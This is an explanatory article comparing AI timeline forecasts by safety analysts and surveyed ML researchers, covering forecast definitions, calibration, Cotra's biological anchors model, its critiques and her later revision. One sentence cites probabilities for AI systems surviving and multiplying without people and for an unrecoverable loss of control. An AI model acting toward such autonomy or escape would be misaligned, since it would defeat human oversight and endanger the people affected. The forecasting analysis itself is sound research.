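# Timeline forecasts by AI safety analysts and by surveyed machine learning researchers

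## The two groups, the events they forecast, and what calibration means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the level at which machines can do most or all of the work that people do. Since 2016 two groups have repeatedly made such forecasts. Safety analysts work for, or receive money from, organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Machine learning (ML) researchers give their forecasts in surveys sent to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Both groups have changed their dates since 2020. A forecast can stay the same because it was right or because the forecaster ignored new evidence, so the size of these changes alone does not show which group is more reliable.

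These forecasts influence funding. Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* about what would change if powerful AI looked at least 30 years off. Cotra thought her employer would talk much less about AI and turn to slower work, such as reaching high-school students.

### Who the forecasters are

There are few safety analysts, and most publish their forecasts under their own names. Cotra's biological anchors model, released in 2020 with *Draft report on AI timelines*, uses comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a powerful AI system. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit funded by donations and grants that revises its forecasts every few months. Analysts like these may spend months on a model and then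 adjust its output using their own judgement.

The surveyed researchers are a large, anonymous group. The main series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The first round, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), received replies from 352 of 1,634 authors at two conferences (21%). The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six publication venues and received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted.

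Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that people answered earlier surveys more or less off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting. Safety analysts forecast early dates partly because people who already expect powerful AI soon have more reason to choose AI safety as a career. The survey team tries to avoid this kind of self-selection by inviting everyone it can reach and keeping the invitation vague.

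When Kokotajlo changes a date, he has changed his mind, but the ESPAI date may change simply because different people answered the survey. Grace and colleagues checked whether expanding from two venues to six had affected the 2023 results and found no notable effect on opinion.

The two groups overlap, starting with who runs the surveys. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts, the organisation behind ESPAI, in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation concerned with AI risk, and considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. AI Impacts lists Kokotajlo as a past contributor. As part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, recommended $345,000 for an expert survey by AI Impacts.

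Safety-minded people wrote the survey questions, but most of the answers came from other researchers. Some safety researchers do publish at the surveyed conferences, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that they are probably keener than others to take part. Grace gives a rough upper limit on their share, based on the 10.3% of respondents in 2023 who reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Leaving out everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought did not change the median answer on extinction risk.

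That check covers only risk, but a bound for dates is easy to work out. The survey's combined forecast is an average of individual probabilities. If the keenest tenth of respondents had all been certain that the event would happen by the year to which the whole sample gave 50%, the other nine-tenths would have averaged 44% for that year. The true distortion is presumably much smaller than this gap.

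### Four events

The main ESPAI question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The word "every" makes this a hard standard to meet, since HLMI would not have arrived if machines could do everything except rewire old houses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while nearly everyone still goes to work. Respondents also assume that human science continues without major disruption.

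Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same idea to occupations. It arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. This gap is wider than the similar definitions would suggest. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain it, and much of it may come from the wording of the questions.

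Safety analysts use the term transformative AI (TAI), which they define by its effects on the world. Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant this to be mostly a looser standard than human-level AI. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Cotra's report defines TAI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy now grows 2 to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20 to 30% a year.

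Cotra dated something narrower than that. She told Filan that she estimated when someone could afford the computation to train a single model which, copied and used everywhere, would have this effect. She used that year as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI, but said TAI might come sooner (for example, through a collection of specialised systems) or later (for want of suitable training data). Other writers use the term without a growth figure. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several definitions, including AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work.

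Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosest of the four terms, means AI about as capable as people across most mental work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that cost four times as much as a person could pass that test and still fail the HLMI test, even on non-physical tasks.

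The abbreviation HLMI refers to different events in different sources. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and meant machines that did more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AIs better than humans at every cognitive task, and the forecasters who answered gave it a median of 2030. That date is not directly comparable with the researchers' 2047, which is for all work rather than only cognitive tasks.

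One person can hold four different dates without contradiction. Take an invented forecaster in 2026:

- **AGI, 2033.** Physical work does not count, so she puts it first.
- **TAI, 2038.** She thinks growth of 20 to 30% a year needs robots that can build factories and power stations, though they need not be able to do everything.
- **HLMI, 2046.** This has to wait for the last awkward manual job, and for machines to become cheaper than people at it.
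- **FAOL, 2050.** Nobody told her to set aside the chance of a war or a collapse in research, so she allows for one.

A colleague who believed that automated scientists alone could speed up growth that much might put TAI first and be just as consistent.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra estimated the probability of four events by the end of that year. She gave 10% to near-full automation of AI research and development, 5% to an AI that beats the world's leading expert in any domain, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

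### A forecast is a curve

Careful forecasters estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each year. These probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and never falls. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% points, defined the same way, show how wide the uncertainty is. Two forecasters with the same median of 2045 have very different opinions if one puts the 10% point in 2030 and the other puts it in 2043.

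The researchers' curves for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) show why the median alone can mislead. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 69 years apart, but the curves reached 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

In ESPAI, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps require a number of judgements. The group's median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may not be the year the middle respondent would name.

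The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes earlier than the median, sometimes by years. Journalists confused the two when reporting how Kokotajlo's forecasts had changed, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them in January 2026.

Some forecasts depend on a condition that is easily left out when they are quoted. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%), and the median falls in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*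 (2026), the AI Futures Project's dates have also been conditional, assuming that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

### Date, wait, accuracy and calibration

Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' median date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, but the remaining wait fell by about a sixth, from 45 years to 38. Someone who always answers "thirty years away" shows the opposite pattern: the wait stays constant, and the date moves a year later each year.

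The date is the better thing to track, though it should move slightly later as years pass without the event, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance of an event happening by 2026, and 2026 ends without it. The remaining 80% becomes the new total, so the new median is the year by which the old forecast reached 60%. A date that stays the same as the years pass therefore already reflects some evidence of faster progress.

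Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Forecasts can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. To illustrate this, three invented forecasters each give probabilities for the same 20 events, 14 of which happen.

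| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Events expected | Events that happened | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all 20 | 14 | 14 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for all 20 | 19 | 14 | 0.27 |
| C | 90% for ten, 50% for the other ten | 9 and 5 | 9 and 5 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. B is overconfident. A and C are both calibrated, but C is more accurate because only C could tell the likelier events from the others.

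If a forecaster is calibrated, about half of the events should happen before the forecaster's median years, and about eight in ten between the 10% and 90% years. The whole curve can be too early or too late, or it can be too narrow, so that events keep falling outside it on both sides. Forecasters who suspect their curves are too narrow can widen them in advance. One contributor to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had a model that forecast when an AI would be so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The model estimated a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The contributor felt this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

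### An event that happens only once

Calibration can't be measured directly on HLMI, which will arrive once or never. If 2027 ends without it, the researchers, who gave that outcome 90%, will have been right in a sense, but so will anyone who gave it 60% or 99%. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so measuring it requires forecasts of smaller events whose dates have already passed, such as benchmark scores, company revenues, and particular tasks like folding laundry.

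In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, including organizing a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She put about 80% on each, so she expected to get four right. Five forecasts are too few to measure her calibration well. If the tasks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all five right about a third of the time, and three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

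Twenty forecasts would be better. B's record in the table would occur by luck only once in roughly three thousand tries, again assuming the events were independent. Events in AI seldom are, because a single breakthrough can bring a dozen milestones forward together and a shortage of chips can delay them all. Twenty forecasts may therefore carry only as much information as five or six independent ones.

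A fair count includes every forecast whose date has passed, even if the predicted event did not happen. Someone who counts only the milestones that AI has already reached will find that most arrived earlier than forecast, and will conclude that forecasters are too cautious.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, on the same questions about 2025. Those with later dates scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on HLMI if only one of them thinks high scores will soon lead to automated research. Much of the disagreement over dates is about that step. A good record on small events is evidence that a forecaster handles probabilities well, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about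 whether high scores will soon lead to automated research.

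## The 2020 biological anchors model

People have tried for decades to predict when powerful AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 arithmetic operations a second. He expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Cotra told Filan that such forecasts came out too early because they left out the computation needed to find the right program. Even with a computer powerful enough to run a brain, that search could take vastly more computation than running the program. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was the first thorough public attempt to estimate how much computation the search would take.

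Cotra posted a draft of her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. She warned that many of the numbers were still changing and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. The conclusions were her own, but the report grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

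Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She then estimated when a developer could afford to train one, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper computers and bigger budgets.

### The cost of training a brain-sized model

A neural network learns by trial and error. It makes a guess about an example, and the training program then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the next guess is slightly better. Cotra estimated the cost of the whole process with a formula:

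training operations = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds. KP^α is the number of training examples, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier machine learning results.

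The estimate of F starts with the brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that each firing does the work of one to ten operations. That makes roughly 10^15 operations a second. Many people suspect that the brain does a lot more computation inside its neurons. For that to raise the total much, each neuron's interior would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse, because synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one.

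Cotra then adjusted this figure in both directions, as she explained to Filan. A transformative model could lack some human skills, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be about a hundred times worse than their natural counterparts. An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera, takes fewer resources to make, and has far more "megapixels". On balance, she set F at ten times the brain's figure, or 10^16.

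The number of parameters follows from F. In the neural networks of 2020, each parameter accounted for between 1 and 100 operations every time the network ran. To keep up with a person, a model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Combined with F, these ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had fewer than 2 × 10^11 parameters.

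Larger models need more training examples, though the number grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters (Cotra set the scaling exponent α at about 0.8). A model of this size would need roughly 10^13 examples. If each example lasted one subjective second, training would take 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions rather than single middle values and got about ten times more, 10^30.

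The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second is enough for predicting the next word of a text, but running a research project might require months. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute needed for training by about thirty million.

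The argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills over weeks or months, as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that each lasted years, and training might have to do something similar. The argument for short horizons is that long tasks often break down into short ones. *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives the example of a model trained only to read part of an essay and write a good next sentence. By repeating that step, it could write a whole essay without having trained on the longer task.

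Cotra expected short-horizon training to be useful well before it was transformative. She guessed that it could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. In her example of customer service calls, a developer would train a language model on internet text, tune it on call transcripts, and then improve it using people's ratings of its answers. Companies later built general chatbots in much the same way.

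### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis, or anchor. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. She added three more anchors based on other biological quantities. The sizes below are medians from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, and the weights are Cotra's.

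| Anchor | Operations to train, with 2020 methods | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | more than evolution | 10% | 100% |

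Each weight is the probability that the cheapest training run that would work costs about as much as that anchor predicts.

The lifetime anchor estimates training computation from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 32 years, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra raised the figure by several factors of ten because people design less efficient learners than evolution did. She still thought this anchor was unlikely to be right, since neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill.

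The genome anchor assumes a model that computes as fast as the human brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It also assumes very long horizons, because evolution got its feedback one generation at a time. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find a design that compact. She kept the anchor mainly as a rough guide to how much of a model's training might need long horizons.

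The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, which gives around 3 × 10^24 operations a second. Over the hundreds of millions of years since the first neurons, the total is about 10^41 operations.

Cotra gave only a 10% chance that even this much computation would not be enough, because she thought machine learning already did much better than evolution. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than our ancestors did in one second, so by evolution's standard it should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. She could imagine someone defending a probability of 25%, but not 50%.

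Cotra also had to explain why nobody had already built a transformative model. Some of her distributions, especially the lifetime one, assigned substantial probability to amounts of computation that companies could easily afford in 2020. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built such a model for profit. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 operations and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

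Cotra presented the remaining weights as personal judgements. She took the long-horizon network as a cautious default and put the probability at 80% that it, or something needing less compute, would work. She could see how someone else might put it at one third. A reader who accepted that figure but kept the rest of the model would get a median compute requirement above the long-horizon anchor, and so a much later date.

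### Better algorithms, cheaper computers and bigger budgets

All these figures are based on the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that, every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed for the same result. She capped the total gain at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

She had little evidence for this rate. In a passage reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), she wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one.

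Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, so the number of operations required had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She had not examined it in detail, but Christiano told her it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

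Cotra chose a slower rate of algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown's because image classification has a simple score that many researchers compete to improve. Nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, since none existed. Progress would have to carry over from other tasks, and it might have to happen separately in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change her assumption, some to a faster rate.

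Without a ceiling, halving the requirement every 16 months for 30 years reduces it by a factor of about six million, while halving it every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of about four thousand. This gap is larger than the one between the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, to which Cotra gave far more attention. Data from after 2020 showed much faster progress than she had assumed.

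In Epoch AI's summary, the cost of an operation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. Cotra started her spending forecast from AlphaStar's training run, which cost about $1 million. She expected the cost of the largest run to rise rapidly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. Spending would stop outgrowing the economy once a single run cost 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based that limit on government projects such as the Manhattan Project.

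### From operations to years

The model calculates a probability for each year by comparing the number of operations a developer could afford with the distribution of operations needed. If every anchor were a single number, the probability would follow the running totals in the table above, jumping to 5% in the year 10^28 operations became affordable, to 25% at 10^32, and eventually to 90%. Cotra assumed that the remaining 10% would not be reached this century. Because each anchor is a wide distribution, the probability rises smoothly rather than in steps.

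The running total passes 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, at around 3 × 10^34 operations. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23, nearly 12 orders of magnitude less. Alexander puts Cotra's expected growth from algorithms, prices and budgets combined at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years and twelve take about 22, which gives a median of 2042.

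The full model's median was ten years later because growth in the model slows. A rough reconstruction shows the effect. It uses Cotra's doubling times, has better algorithms halve the compute needed every two and a half years, and caps budgets at 1% of US GDP. It also assumes that algorithms stop improving after a hundredfold gain, which is towards the low end of her ceilings.

| Year | Budget for one run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Equivalent operations with 2020 methods |
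|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 million | 10^17 | 1 | 10^23 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 16 | 10^29 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 100 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 100 | 2 × 10^34 |

The total grows about sevenfold a year until 2025, as budgets catch up with what companies can afford, and then about 2.5-fold a year. By the mid-2040s, both algorithms and budgets have reached their limits. After that, only falling prices and a growing economy increase the total, by about 36% a year, so it takes more than seven years to grow tenfold. The total reaches 3 × 10^34 in about 2051.

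According to Epoch AI, the median in Cotra's own model was 2052, with a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, when data shortages or new regulations could hinder progress. She thought it was too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would have had time to find other approaches.

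Cotra also ran the model with the most conservative and the most aggressive inputs she found plausible. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 18% in the best-guess version, 2% in the conservative one and 45% in the aggressive one. The median arrival dates ranged from about 2040 to 2090. Her own estimate of the probability by 2036 was roughly 15%.

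Open Philanthropy cared more about the probability of transformative AI by 2036 than about the median. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the foundation was already making grants on that assumption. Cotra told Filan that the decision depended on whether there was a plausible case for arrival within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation could put more money into AI risk and make more specific bets, since the companies and methods that would matter might already exist. Her model supported the assumption, and would also have supported it with a median of 2045 or 2060.

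Some readers thought the range between the aggressive and conservative versions should have been wider. Cotra's estimate of the operations needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude, yet she entered the rates of progress in prices and algorithms as single values. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who judged the model overconfident for this reason. In 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had already pointed out that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation needed and relatively little on prices, algorithms and budgets.

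Cotra published the model with a spreadsheet, so readers could replace the inputs they disliked. One reviewer of the draft considered this the model's great strength and compared the model to those used in climate science. For example, someone who believed that data would run out before computing power could enter a larger requirement and a slower rate of improvement and still use the rest of the model. Another early reader dropped the genome anchor and gave more weight to shorter horizons, which made the forecast date earlier. The same reader also expected smaller budgets, which made it later, and arrived at about 2055.

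### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism came in late 2021 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He placed the report in a long line of failed biology-based forecasts, beginning with Moravec's. He also cited Platt's law, named for the writer Charles Platt, who remarked that people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's report was published in 2020 and arrived at 2050, 30 years later. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs had ended up at the number that sounds reasonable to forecasters.

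Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the comparison with past forecasts did little to undermine the report. Platt's law holds only loosely, since Moravec's date was 22 years away when he gave it and the median of the researchers surveyed in 2016 was 45 years away. Cotra's method also differs from always saying "thirty years", because the same calculation done a decade earlier should have given roughly the same date. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and didn't accept it. He thought anyone looking back could find some trend that had held, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand.

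Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to comparing AI with brains or evolution at all. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so we can infer almost nothing about how many operations an AI needs from the number in a brain or in all of evolution. Wide error bars do not help if the estimate measures the wrong quantity.

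This is a strong argument against taking any single anchor literally, but a weaker one against the whole set. The anchors range from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution, so Cotra assumes very little about how brains and computers compare. Because the range is so wide, the median is determined by the weights she gives the anchors, which are a matter of judgement.

Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, because thirty years is a long time in AI research and researchers actively look for ways to get results with less computing power. Cotra could answer that her model already included better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argued that a smooth rate of improvement can't represent a change of method. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years, then programmers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched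 AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because, before deep learning, researchers had no good way to turn extra computing power into better play on anything like that scale.

In his own text, Yudkowsky included a good question from Open Philanthropy's side about how he could know that 2050 was too late if the biological numbers were uninformative. He conceded that the question had some merit, but replied that his own view of the field, which did not depend on the uninformative method, suggested an earlier date.

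In Alexander's reading, Yudkowsky's view implied a date before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded soon or stalled, since a stall would still leave researchers decades to find something better. Alexander argues that by 2026 deep learning was succeeding. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, as Cotra's model assumed, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He treats the main innovation of 2024, letting models compute for longer before they answer, as a small change to the trend, while Yudkowsky's defenders see it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. On either reading, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, although he had also suspected that models built like GPT-3 would not improve far beyond its level.

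In a narrower criticism, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, by Alexander's account, saw the model as an elaborate wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power. If prices keep falling, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. Without the assumption of falling prices, the model is mostly a forecast of algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist noted was based on one paper about image classifiers.

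Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date once those are granted. But cheaper computation is central to this forecast. With prices frozen at their 2020 level, the reconstruction above reaches only about 5 × 10^30 operations in 2050, which is enough for the lifetime anchor but falls short of every other anchor's median. Nostalgebraist was right that a few trends drive the result, though the one that turned out to matter most was the rate of algorithmic progress, which he had mentioned almost in passing.

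Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms but still defended the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he argued that its value lay in setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model by trial and error is a crude way to build transformative AI, and researchers may well find something cheaper, so the year in which the crude way becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. In his earlier summary of the report, he said he leaned towards thinking it too conservative. He considered the evolution anchor especially cautious because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection.

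The limit is soft because the crude approach might not work. Karnofsky acknowledged that computing power might not be the main obstacle, and that giving an AI enough attempts at a task like scientific research could be prohibitively difficult. Yudkowsky doubted that the approach would work at all, so he did not think it set any limit.

Reading the model as an upper limit fits how Open Philanthropy used it, but it also makes the model hard to prove wrong, because an early arrival is consistent with any upper limit. Cotra's published forecast was easier to prove wrong, because she gave a probability for every year and put only about 8% of the total before 2030.

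## Later models and revisions by safety analysts, 2022 to 2026

Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050, her 2020 estimate, to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022). She raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, a factor of about three. She was therefore treating everything she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

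### Cotra's reasons for moving ten years earlier

The most important reason was that she had changed her view of what transformative AI would require. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough. Suppose humans would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If AI systems that speed up this work tenfold were available from the start, it would take one year. The arrival date of an AI scientist would then depend mostly on when AI could automate AI research.

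This lower bar also made it look as if training would need less compute. Cotra had given weight to long horizons because she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills efficiently, as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train this ability with little compute, but a model that only had to improve other AI systems might not need it. Programming also suits short-horizon training because most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is left out of the published paper.

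She therefore added a hypothesis that required less training compute, in which developers simply scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. In her original short-horizon anchor, she assumed that a training example lasted about 32 subjective seconds on average, compared with about one second for a language model.

Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in her model, that difference equals almost two years of progress. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling, but this changed her forecast only slightly, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling it up would work.

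Cotra had assumed that the number of training examples should grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that the two should grow in proportion to make the best use of computation. Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so for her the result meant more data and a later date for transformative AI. A commenter objected that a better training recipe can't make training more expensive, since developers can still use the old one. Both positions are coherent, because the result points to a later date if a transformative model must be brain-sized and optimally trained, but to an earlier one if it only has to reach a certain level of performance.

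Other commenters criticised the shape of Cotra's new probability curve, which rose by about 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. She replied that fast-growing budgets made the next two decades unusually likely to produce transformative AI, and that spending could not keep growing at that rate for long. One commenter agreed that growth would slow at some point but said her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure it would slow right around 2040.

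Cotra also described pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look worse, which gave her a reason to revise too little. She also faced pressure in the other direction, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late but very little that they were too early. She expected her numbers to stay volatile.

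The ten-year shift overstates how much new evidence Cotra thought she had seen, because she had also changed what she counted as a transformative model since 2020. The evidence about prices and benchmarks alone would have moved the date by less. A commenter on the same post warned that he or she had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Cotra's report had used a doubling time of two and a half years, and she had left that input largely unchanged.

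### AI that speeds up AI research

In the 2020 model, algorithms and chips improve at fixed rates, no matter how capable AI becomes. In her 2022 post, Cotra said a better model would relate progress to research effort. Profitable AI would attract more investment, and AI systems that were not yet transformative could do some of the research. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson with developing it.

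Davidson's full model, published in 2023, kept the basic comparison between available and required computation and added a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The loop has little effect while AI can do few research tasks, so it shortens the later part of the timeline much more than the earlier part.

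Davidson's 2043 is close to Cotra's 2040, but this is weak confirmation because Cotra had drawn on his research when she revised her date. Alexander also points out that the missing feedback loop can't explain why the 2020 forecast already looked too late by early 2026. AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by then, and even 2043 looked too late to him, so the cause had to be something that affected the years before the loop began.

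### Checking the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, comparing its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's model. The key quantity is effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

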